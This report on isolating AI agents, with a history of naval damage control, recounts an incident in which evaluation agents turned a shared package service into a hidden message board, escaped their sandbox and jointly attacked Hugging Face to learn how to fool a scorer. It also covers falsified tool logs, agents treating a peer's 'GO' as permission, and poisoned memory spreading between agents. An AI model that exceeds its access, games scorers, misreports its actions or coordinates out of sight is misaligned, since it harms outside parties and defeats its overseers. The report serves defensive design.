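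*Sandlock* (2026) proposes finer rules that distinguish reading from sending and one part of a site from another. The shop could then allow requests to the refund page and block file uploads. If the agent needs to upload files, the proxy has to check whose account will receive them instead. Anthropic's repair did this with a second proxy, which accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine.

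To apply such rules, a proxy must decrypt traffic, and the operator has to set up the agent's programs to accept this. Claude Code's standard proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. It relies on the address the program gives, so a program may be able to disguise where the data is going.

Anthropic put its new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. This choice is understandable, but it fits poorly with the rule that enforcement should be outside the agent's reach. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

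The standard components, such as gVisor and the hypervisor, held up in all three products, but Anthropic's custom-built proxy failed. The company therefore advises others to be wary of custom components. The advice is sensible, but the kernel flaws of 2026 were in some of the most widely used software in the world. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent also escaped its sandbox by exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities.

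### Bulkheads and cells in software

An agent can also do damage without crossing any boundary, by using up something that other programs need. Nygard (2007), in *Release It!*, modeled a way to prevent this on the ship's bulkhead. According to the opening of his chapter, in O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, the most common form is separate servers, because a hardware fault in one leaves the others running. The same idea works on a smaller scale. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* describes how a program that waits on one unresponsive service can use up its connections until it can't reach any service.

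Suppose the shop's website and its support agent share a pool of 100 connections. The payment company stops responding, and the agent retries five times a second. Each attempt holds a connection for 30 seconds before timing out. After 20 seconds the agent has taken all 100, and customers cannot log in. If the agent instead has its own pool of 20, it uses those up in four seconds and the website keeps the other 80.

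In his 2008 slides *Failure Comes in Flavors*, Nygard sums up the aim of dividing a system as "Save part of the ship, at least." The drawback is that a busy pool cannot use idle connections in another. He also shows that two services with separate pools will still fail together if both depend on the same third service, unless that service has separate servers for each.

A service can be divided further into cells, each a complete, independent copy that handles some of the customers. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces the idea to ships' bulkheads. A simple program called a router sends each customer to the right cell. With ten equal cells, each would serve 2,000 of the shop's 20,000 customers, and a failure in one would leave the other 18,000 unaffected. To limit leaks as well as outages, each cell also needs its own database and credentials.

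All the cells depend on the router, so AWS wants it only to direct traffic. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* adds that operators often undo the division by letting cells share data or updating them all at once.

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025, one caused by a faulty data file and the other involving a setting. Such changes used to reach its whole network almost instantly. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that most of them now go out in stages and are automatically reversed if something breaks. The company also runs separate copies of the service that executes customers' programs, and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. It expects that a bad change to this service would now affect only a small percentage of those customers. Cloudflare uses this process often, deploying changes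 more than 50 times in some weeks, but the prediction of how many customers a serious fault would affect is the company's own.

An agent's operator could try a new model or a new set of instructions in one cell for a week before introducing it to the rest. For a new model, this requires a provider that lets customers keep using the old one in the meantime. Cells help much less against hidden text that works on every copy of the model, since an attacker can open an account in each cell.

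### Speed, lost functions and visibility

Isolation takes time to set up. In a test in *Readie* (2026), a container for an agent's code took 17.4 seconds to become ready. That delay hardly matters when the shop answers an email, but it would annoy a customer in a live chat. Downloading and unpacking software took 15.0 of the 17.4 seconds, while starting the container and loading the software took 2.1. Creating the boundary itself can be very quick, and Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Operators can therefore avoid most of the delay by keeping sandboxes prepared in advance, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) suggests. Some delays will remain, because in 30.8% of the sessions that *Readie* examined, the agent requested new software packages after its first turn.

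Using one sandbox for many jobs would save this time, but NVIDIA warns that old sandboxes collect credentials, code and files that make them more valuable to an attacker. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, so that nothing carries over between users. In the shop, text hidden in one ticket could otherwise make the agent leave behind a file that affects the next customer's ticket.

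Once the sandbox is running, the slowdown is usually small. In *Airlock* (2026), a strong sandbox raised the computer's own processing time per task by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of that time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment, gVisor slowed file reads by roughly 20 to 40% without noticeably delaying the agent's responses. The slowdown would be larger for an agent that spends hours compiling software.

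Users complain more often about lost functions. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use programming agents and found that 26 of them, or 38.2%, currently ran one in a sandbox. Of the 33 who had ever done so, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set everything up again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, and 60% of those who had never used a sandbox had not considered it. Prasakis found the respondents through his contacts, a start-up community and his university, and a third of them worked in security, so the rate of sandbox use among all users of programming agents may well be lower.

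Isolation also hides the agent from the people who protect the company. Many businesses install security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When they tried Cowork, this software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An agent can delete a database in nine seconds, so logs retrieved afterwards would help only with the investigation.

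Operators can regain some view of what the agent does by recording what crosses the boundary. The agent cannot alter those records if they are kept outside the boundary, but many products don't offer them. Of the five sandboxes Prasakis tested, including his own, only Docker Sandboxes listed the addresses an agent had contacted. Such a list might not have revealed the attack on Cowork, because the stolen files went to the same address as Claude's ordinary traffic.

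## Shared services and messages that connect isolated agents

An agent in a sandbox usually still needs some things from outside it. An agent that writes software needs to install packages (ready-made code), and an agent that answers customers needs their order history. If ten agents in ten sandboxes get these things from one service, the service connects them, much as hollow propeller shafts let water past the bulkheads of the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad in 2018. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used a connection like this to organise an attack on another company. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and some of its staff had seen them exchanging messages weeks earlier.

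### Finding the connections

Two agents can be connected even if nobody gave them a way to communicate. The table lists five common connections, with a test for each.

| Connection | How one agent's failure reaches another | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | Every agent can read, change or delete whatever the credential allows | Revoke one agent's key in a test copy and see which other agents stop working |
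| Common package or storage service | One agent leaves a message or a harmful file, and another collects it | Write a random marker from one sandbox and look for it from another |
| Shared memory | Text saved in one session enters a later one | Save a marker, end the session, and look for it in a new session for another customer |
| Shared supplier | A theft, outage or bad update at the supplier affects every agent that depends on it | List each agent's suppliers, and their suppliers, then block one in a test copy and see what stops |
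| Trusted output | One agent follows another's message as though its own user had written it | Have one agent ask for something harmless outside the task and see whether the next agent does it |

Suppose the online shop divides its customers among ten cells, each with its own database, but the agents in all ten install software from one package service with one key. An agent in the third cell can then leave a file there that an agent in the seventh cell reads. If an agent replaces a package, all ten cells may install the replacement. In the beta-factor model, the package service is a common cause of failure, which a diagram of the ten separate databases would not show.

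Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, used the marker test on software that researchers use to run many agents at once. They started two containers with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a programming agent, and set up a small service in the first. The second container had no copy of the three freshly generated markers, but they could read the markers from inside it through the service, because both containers were on the same network. The read failed when they switched off the second container's network. It also failed with Harbor, a similar tool that gives each session its own network.

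The same researchers examined 14 such deployments and found other connections above the network level. One scoring program gave two attempts at a task differently named result files but the same working folder, so one attempt could overwrite the other's work. Several web-browsing tests used shared accounts on shared websites. In the marker test, the researchers had to give the second container the first one's address, so the test proves that a path exists but not that an agent would find it.

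A marker that fails to arrive proves less, because it rules out only the path the tester tried. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents got out of it.

### The message board

OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, many of which have no direct internet access. The models still need packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, many sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential.

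On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was impossible by mistake, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding these notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential already allowed them to write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

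By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that made Artifactory send their requests to the internet. In June, OpenAI began training a new experimental model to be highly persistent. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs from a talk by OpenAI's staff that this model could benefit from messages earlier models had left. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights to Artifactory.

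OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The table follows its technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
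| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator's rights | Took Artifactory offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–7 July | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance | Rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the known flaw, removed the shared credential from new work, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
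| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Hugging Face had already revoked credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files | Made the link to the attack, informed Hugging Face and cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory |

The rebuild in early July deleted the message board as a side effect. The responders had repaired the flaw they knew about, but the sandboxes still shared a service. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent succeeded by another route, and agents had a new message board later that day.

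### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI resumed, tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in software. As proof, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents did there. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Some that had been given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat through Artifactory and noticed traces of packages that other agents had fetched. One of them started a message board by writing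 messages in folder names, which required only the permissions to install packages. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. Users had left them publicly exposed. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack that combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials for other services and copied four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

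The agents had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. An operator would probably not have foreseen any reason for an agent to attack Hugging Face, which is a good argument for estimating the blast radius from what agents can reach rather than from what they seem to have reason to do.

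An estimate based on one agent at a time would also have been too low. METR found that the agents together reached goals that one long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. They divided up the work, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent, whose self-chosen name began with PHASEONE, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

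Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. It did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

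### What OpenAI and its critics say

OpenAI stresses that this was a test environment. It had run the models without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its customers' agents have, so that it could measure the most the models could do. When it later ran ExploitGym with the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

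The distinction is fair, since few businesses instruct their agents to break into software and most use models with more safeguards than these had. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the event, and had improved its monitors with hindsight. A hundredfold reduction would still leave some failures among tens of thousands of agents, and the message board let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody acted on it. On 27 June, the alert worked and the responders found the message board, but the run continued.

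Critics focus on those decisions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe 64 days of operational failures, from the first sighting on 26 May to the shutdown of the last copy of the model on 29 July. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents diverts investigators from the managers who set the goals and loosened the rules. Their article places METR's 1,200 agents on the June board, although METR counted them in July, but this doesn't affect the argument. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep likewise blames the people who decided it was safe to continue after the warnings.

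Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and that its report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism, but its two documents of 26 August differ on how much. The technical report says early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, while the summary says they "should" have.

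Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that anyone had lost the ability to control these agents. For July, the timeline better supports Nguyen and colleagues. OpenAI could have left the evaluations off until someone had worked out what else the sandboxes shared, and on 20 July it removed Artifactory from them completely. The researchers' doubt is more persuasive for the future, because agents found a new route within about a day of the restart, and a better model may find routes that reviewers would not list.

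Part of the trouble was that the warnings did not fit the usual categories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using forbidden strategies on hard tasks. Two programs exchanging files through a permitted service may look normal to a security team, but should alarm anyone who knows that the programs are supposed to work alone. OpenAI has since written rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

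### How unsafe work spreads

METR counted 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help with cheating and were inclined to help their "peers".

OpenAI recounts that one agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, though the second had no more right to approve the attack than the first. Some agents refused, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

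Researchers had shown earlier that text could spread between AI systems by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the Morris II experiment, first published in 2024, which used email assistants and 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. A poisoned email contained instructions for the assistant to copy the email's text into its replies and add private information. In one set-up, about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. In a chain of 20 assistants, the attack still worked almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers built the email system themselves, and nobody has seen this worm spread in public email.

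Wu and colleagues tested a situation closer to the Hugging Face case, in which an agent inherits another's unsafe work. They wrote 20 scenarios, such as a software release or a medical message, each with a harmful action that the rules forbade. In the normal condition, the agent received a legitimate task, and in the direct condition, an openly harmful request. In the third condition, it received the record of an earlier agent that had investigated the task and was about to take the harmful action, followed by the single instruction "Continue".

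The four model set-ups in the main comparison took the harmful action in 0–5% of scenarios on normal tasks and in 40–95% after inheriting the unsafe work. The rates after inheriting unsafe work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than for direct requests, so some agents that would have refused a harmful request carried it out when it looked like unfinished work. Each agent tried each scenario once, so 5% is a single scenario and the exact rates are uncertain. The unsafe records were also written by a modified model with weakened safeguards, and real records might be less persuasive. The increase over normal tasks is still too large to explain by chance, and it agrees with Vaid's finding that cheating spreads among teammates.

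The researchers explain the spread with the mathematics of epidemics. Let *d* be the average number of other agents that one affected agent passes its work to before it recovers or someone stops it, and let *q* be the chance that each of them adopts the work and passes it on in turn. Each affected agent then leads to

R = d × q

further ones on average. If q is 0.4 and d is 2, R is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five agents on average, before it dies out. If d is 3, R is 1.2, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents. With a q of 0.95, an affected agent could pass its work to only about one other before R reached 1. The 0.4 and 0.95 are illustrations borrowed from the experiment, which measured harmful actions and did not test whether agents would pass the work on.

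This model also shows why a low failure rate for single agents is not very reassuring. If one ticket in 10,000 starts an unsafe strategy, and the shop closes 500 a day, the chance of at least one start within 30 days is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%. Better AI models lower that chance, and cutting the connections lowers d, which limits the damage after the first failure.

More encouraging results come from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL. The researchers put six agents on a shared programming project and gave one of them an ideology and a drive to spread it, using instructions that another model had refined over many rounds. That agent could only send messages. At the end, the researchers checked whether the other agents had written the ideology into their own memory files.

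Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread widely. A belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents adopted the ideas. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped nearly all transmission. The study calls the risk "real but currently limited".

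The two studies differ partly because of what agents were asked to accept. A message about machine supremacy has nothing to do with a programming task, so a good model has reason to ignore it. The work that agents inherited from Wu and colleagues' model looked like the task itself, and the messages about Hugging Face offered help with a problem the recipients already had. A warning about strange ideologies may therefore protect agents much less against a useful shortcut. Adding the warning takes almost no effort, but operators should not rely on it instead of separating agents.

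### Memory that outlives a session

Starting each session in a new sandbox removes the files an agent left in the old one, but not what it saved elsewhere. Many agents keep notes about users and past work, and their software loads these notes at the start of the next session. If hidden text in a ticket causes the shop's agent to save "customers called Smith have approval for full refunds", the false rule remains after the attacker has gone. This is called memory poisoning, and it can harm customers who never received the original message.

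Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether an idea could survive if agents lost their conversation history after each exchange. Two agents exchanged messages and kept only their files afterward. The newly affected agent then met a fresh one, and so on for up to ten steps. One file described the agent's identity, and the software added its contents to the agent's instructions each time. Some ideas lasted all ten steps, usually because they included instructions to copy the text exactly. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to overwrite its identity file. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less often, but it saved the text in additional files.

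In other chains, the message changed as it spread. A call for American dominance became a note about how important the agents' type of computer was, and agents kept passing it on. A search of every memory file for the original wording would have missed these later versions.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies attacks that persist in files and return in later sessions, finds that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing to one. An agent that reads a poisoned file may follow the instructions in it, using all its other permissions. Read-only access can therefore lead to harm, even though it looks safe on a permissions list because an ordinary program with that access cannot damage the file. The study also finds that the danger depends on where in the model's input the software inserts the file's text, so files that load automatically as instructions need the strictest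 control over who can write to them.

In the OpenAI incident, a different internal model found material on 19 July that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, including a stolen signing key and code for using it. The model created a new administrator credential without having to repeat the earlier break-in. Cleaning up after an agent therefore requires replacing keys as well as deleting its accounts.

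The other leftover was in the model that ran the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July. OpenAI had partly trained this model while the first board existed. It found that training had rewarded some unauthorised communication, and that this probably made the idea of using Artifactory more obvious to the agents. Deleting the messages could not remove a habit the model had already learned. Most operators don't train their own models, but a company that trains one on its agents' past work could preserve a bad habit in the same way.

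Operators can limit poisoned memory by giving each customer a separate store and by accepting only fixed fields, such as a delivery preference, instead of free text. Each entry should record which session wrote it and what outside text that session had read. If the shop discovers a malicious ticket, it can delete every entry from the session that read it. Without this record, it may have to delete all the agent's memory, including the useful parts.

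### Closing the connections

Separate credentials are worth having, but they probably would not have prevented the second message board. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another way to communicate two days later. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another.

Stopping agents from writing to the service would help more, but it may not be enough. The agents first noticed one another through traces of the packages they had fetched, and a request for an oddly named file can itself carry a message if others can see it. The safest arrangement is to put all the packages in the sandbox beforehand and remove the service, but this will not suit agents that need new packages partway through a session. The shop could instead give each cell its own copy of the service. Someone would then have to keep ten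 copies up to date, and updating them all at once would bring back the common cause.

*Heat-ray*'s graph can help find the connections that matter most. For each shared service, the operator draws arrows from every agent that can write to it and to every agent or program that uses what it supplies. For OpenAI's sandboxes, which had no direct internet connection, the arrows would lead to Artifactory and from there to the internet. The company now bars its riskiest work from both direct and indirect internet access, and encloses it in two separate layers of network controls.

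Where agents remain connected, a message from one can give another information, but it should never count as permission. In the shop, if the decider's output includes the words "manager approved", the payer should ignore them and look for the approval in a system that only staff can write to. A parent agent should likewise verify its sub-agents' reports. If a sub-agent reports that it has cancelled an order, the parent should check the order.

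The sub-agent's own log may not be good evidence of what it did. METR found clear signs of falsified tool records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where agents had run one command but made it look as though they had run another. All the cases were in small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But an operator who relied on those records alone could have reconstructed the wrong sequence of events.

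Safeguards can also share a weakness with the agents they watch. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for sensors used by the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. That tool had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. Operators should keep monitoring credentials in a separate account that neither agents nor the services they can use can open.

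## How navies learned to control damage, and what drills changed

A bulkhead confines water only while its openings are shut. Sailors, pipes and cables all have to pass through it, and one open door can let water spread to the next compartment. Navies therefore organise their crews to keep track of these openings, close them in time, and deal with any water or fire that gets through.

### How a crew divides the work

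The staff of a central station collect reports and decide where to send people. In October 1966, flares caught fire in a storage locker aboard the US aircraft carrier Oriskany, and Lieutenant Commander Milfred Berg ran the central station with 24 men. According to Middaugh and Pitrof's *Case Studies in Damage Control* (2025), some men answered telephones and passed the news to others with charts of the ship, who reported to Berg. Another sailor kept a status board up to date. Berg ordered the ventilation shut down at once, but after that he depended on reports that came in slowly and contradicted one another.

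Repair parties fight fires, plug holes, prop up weakened bulkheads and run pumps. Each has its own part of the ship and its own store of equipment, so one hit is unlikely to disable them all. When two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark in 1987, the forward repair party lost its senior members and smoke spread into the central station. The officers ran the firefighting from the flight deck instead.

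Everyone also needs accurate charts of the compartments and the openings between them. In 2008, a fire on the carrier George Washington burned for nearly 12 hours. Schaub (2014), in *U.S. Navy Shipboard Damage Control*, lists errors in the charts among the reasons the crew struggled to find and fight it.

Letters on the doors, hatches and valves show the crew when to shut them. The US Navy's three main settings are X-Ray, Yoke and Zebra, and the crew shuts more openings at each successive setting. Norway's navy has a very similar system, which the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part Two Report on the Collision Between the Frigate HNoMS 'Helge Ingstad'* (2021) describes in detail.

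| Norwegian setting | Nearest US setting | Openings the crew must shut | When the Norwegian navy uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Ray | X-Ray | Those marked X | In port in peacetime |
| Yankee | Yoke | Those marked X or Y | At sea in peacetime, or in port in wartime |
| Zulu | Zebra | Those marked X, Y or Z | In war, or when damage is likely |

If a crew kept everything shut all the time, people would have to open and close heavy doors whenever they moved around the ship. The settings let the crew accept more inconvenience as the danger grows.

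After an accident, the crew first tries to confine the water or fire, then to keep the ship stable, and then to restore power, propulsion and weapons. Confinement comes first because pumps can rarely keep up with a large hole. The tasks overlap, since pumps need power and the water used on a fire can capsize a ship. Firefighting water made Stark list by 16 degrees, which put part of the missile hole below the waterline. The crew had set Zebra within about 11 minutes of the first hit, so the new flooding did not spread. Sailors then cut holes in bulkheads above the main deck to drain the trapped water, and the ship survived, though 37 men died.

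### From the North Sea to the firefighting schools

The German navy led the development of these methods before the First World War. From 1906, on the orders of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, engineers built sections of hull and tested them with underwater explosions. Designers gave up some of the crew's comfort for smaller compartments, and sailors trained constantly. The navy's damage control regulations, the *Leckregeln*, contained checklists for use before and during a battle. According to Schaub, they also included the rule that "the control of damage in battle supersedes all other requirements".

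At the Battle of Dogger Bank in 1915, the German cruiser Blücher kept firing for three hours under concentrated British fire before sinking. At Jutland the next year, badly damaged German ships such as the battlecruiser Seydlitz got home for repairs. These ships had both small compartments and well-trained crews, so we cannot tell from their record how much each contributed.

The US Navy studied the German methods after the war and sent translated copies of the regulations to all its largest warships in the early 1920s. Two Navy boards recommended finer subdivision, better drainage, more training, a system for closing openings before battle, and better tracking of damage. In 1930 Robert Carney, a future head of the Navy, warned that aircraft carriers were a tremendous fire hazard and needed special precautions. The Navy did not make damage control a separate trade for sailors until 1948.

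The Second World War tested these methods many times. At Pearl Harbor, torpedoes flooded one side of the battleship West Virginia, and the crew flooded the other side to keep the ship level. Cunard's designer had defended this method against Edward Wilding's doubts after the Titanic sank. West Virginia settled upright on the harbour bottom, and the Navy raised it, rebuilt it and returned it to action in 1944. In May 1942 a bomb killed or injured 66 men aboard the carrier Yorktown and started several fires. The crew limited the damage well enough for the ship to fight at Midway a month later, although it sank at the end of that battle.

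The Navy was also growing so fast that many of its sailors had never been to sea. *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy* (Stewart, 2004) describes seven large firefighting schools, whose courses lasted one to ten days. Instructors demonstrated each piece of equipment, and students then practised with it. On the full course, students also put out real fires in mock-up compartments. In 1943 each school taught about 600 students a month, for a monthly total of about 4,200.

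### The carrier fires of the 1960s

Training later fell behind the weapons that ships carried. The US Navy entered the Vietnam War with firefighting instructions last updated in 1951. Forty-four men died when magnesium flares caught fire aboard Oriskany. The crew had neither equipment nor training for magnesium fires, and the automatic sprinklers made the fire worse because the heat turned their water into flammable hydrogen.

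Nine months later, on 29 July 1967, a rocket went off by accident on the flight deck of the carrier Forrestal. It tore open the fuel tank of another aircraft, and several hundred gallons of burning fuel spread among planes loaded with bombs. The crew went to emergency stations and set Zebra, but the first bomb exploded about 90 seconds after the fire began. Shutting the doors could not confine the fire, because the explosions blew holes in the flight deck that let it into the ship from above. The crew took more than 24 hours to put out the fires below deck. According to Stewart, 134 men died and 161 were injured.

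The Navy investigated the Forrestal fire and, separately, safety on all its carriers. Stewart finds that the Navy carried out most of the resulting recommendations and became substantially better at controlling damage. This took strong and lasting support from the head of the Navy. Gaps in training and equipment were fairly easy to correct, but proposals that conflicted with the Navy's culture or its way of assigning people mostly failed.

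A former frigate captain writing for the U.S. Naval Institute recalls that by the early 2000s, every sailor who joined a US Navy ship had to qualify in basic damage control and take a two-day firefighting course before serving on an emergency team in port. The captain also recalls daily drills that the duty officer was expected to watch and grade.

### Samuel B. Roberts, 1988

The frigate Samuel B. Roberts belonged to the same class as Stark, and its captain, Paul Rinn, had studied alongside Stark's captain. After the attack on Stark, Rinn's crew kept asking him whether the same thing could happen to them.

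The crew had already trained unusually hard. A shipyard strike delayed the frigate by five or six months while new sailors kept arriving, so the officers took them through other unfinished ships for quizzes and scavenger hunts. With the structure still visible, the sailors learned which rooms lay above and below them. The damage control officer, Eric Sorensen, found the official manuals dull and too technical, and wrote a short booklet for this ship with ten "commandments". Sailors carried copies, and officers tested them on it. Sorensen also ran drills more often than usual and stocked extra equipment, and Rinn had sailors learn one another's jobs.

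On 14 April 1988, the frigate Samuel B. Roberts hit an Iranian mine in the Persian Gulf. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Samuel B. Roberts III (FFG-58)*, the explosion blew a 21-foot hole in the hull, flooded the engine room, knocked the main engines off their mountings and split the bulkhead to the next machinery room. It also broke the keel, the ship's backbone, which usually means a ship is lost. Ten men suffered severe wounds, but nobody died. The crew kept the ship afloat, and it returned to service in October 1989.

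The official history credits intensive training and the crew's dedication, but the crew also had some warning. A lookout had spotted three mines ahead, and Rinn had quietly sent everyone to battle stations and ordered men up from the lower compartments. When the ship hit a fourth mine at 4:49 p.m., the crew were awake and ready, and their helmets prevented fatal head injuries. A crew with the same training could have done worse if the mine had exploded while they slept.

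### Helge Ingstad, 2018

The Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS at 04:01 on 8 November 2018, when most of its 137 crew were asleep. The collision damaged about 46 metres of the frigate's side. The ship's design rules were based on a hole of about 18 metres, enough to flood three adjoining compartments. The frigate ran aground ten minutes after the collision.

Water entered three compartments near the frigate's stern. It then began pouring into the gear room, which the collision had not damaged. Water was entering the hollow propeller shafts in the damaged generator room and flowing through them past the next compartment into the gear room. The engineer officer had a chart for judging whether the ship would survive, but it covered only damage to adjoining compartments. The crew did not use the ship's stability calculator because they did not trust it. The engineer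 officer advised the captain to abandon ship, and the captain gave the order at 04:51. Seven people had minor injuries.

The investigators' first findings were mainly about the shafts. Navy Times' *Early report blames confused watchstanders, possible design flaws for Norway's sunken frigate* (2018) reported their view that the flooding had become much more extensive than the original damage indicated. They later calculated what would have happened with the shafts leaking or sealed, and with the ship open or closed. The table shows the results, from the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Stability Calculations Carried Out by the NSIA*.

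| State of the ship | Water passes through the shafts | Shafts sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors and hatches as the crew left them | Capsizes | Capsizes |
| Everything closed that the damage allowed | Stays afloat, listing about 35 degrees | Stays afloat in a better position |

The final report therefore concluded that water passing through the hollow shafts made the ship less stable, but that the failure to close the ship was decisive. The frigate would have sunk even with sealed shafts, and even if it had not run aground. The water from the shafts also alarmed the crew, who had not expected it in the gear room, and contributed to the decision to leave.

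The investigators calculated what the open doors would have done, but the actual sinking was more complicated. They did not calculate the effect of the tugs, which pushed the frigate sideways towards the shore before the flooding became critical. By 10:27 the frigate was listing heavily. The Norwegian navy later salvaged it, but it was beyond economical repair and was sent for scrap, according to Janes.

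The doors were open for several reasons. The frigate was supposed to be sailing at Yankee, but the crew had not shut every opening that setting required, and the ship's own marking plan allowed some doors between watertight compartments to stay open at Yankee. Under the navy's handbook, a general alarm automatically meant Zulu, but the frigate crews had adopted a practice, common in other NATO navies, of leaving doors open at first so people could carry equipment to the damage quickly.

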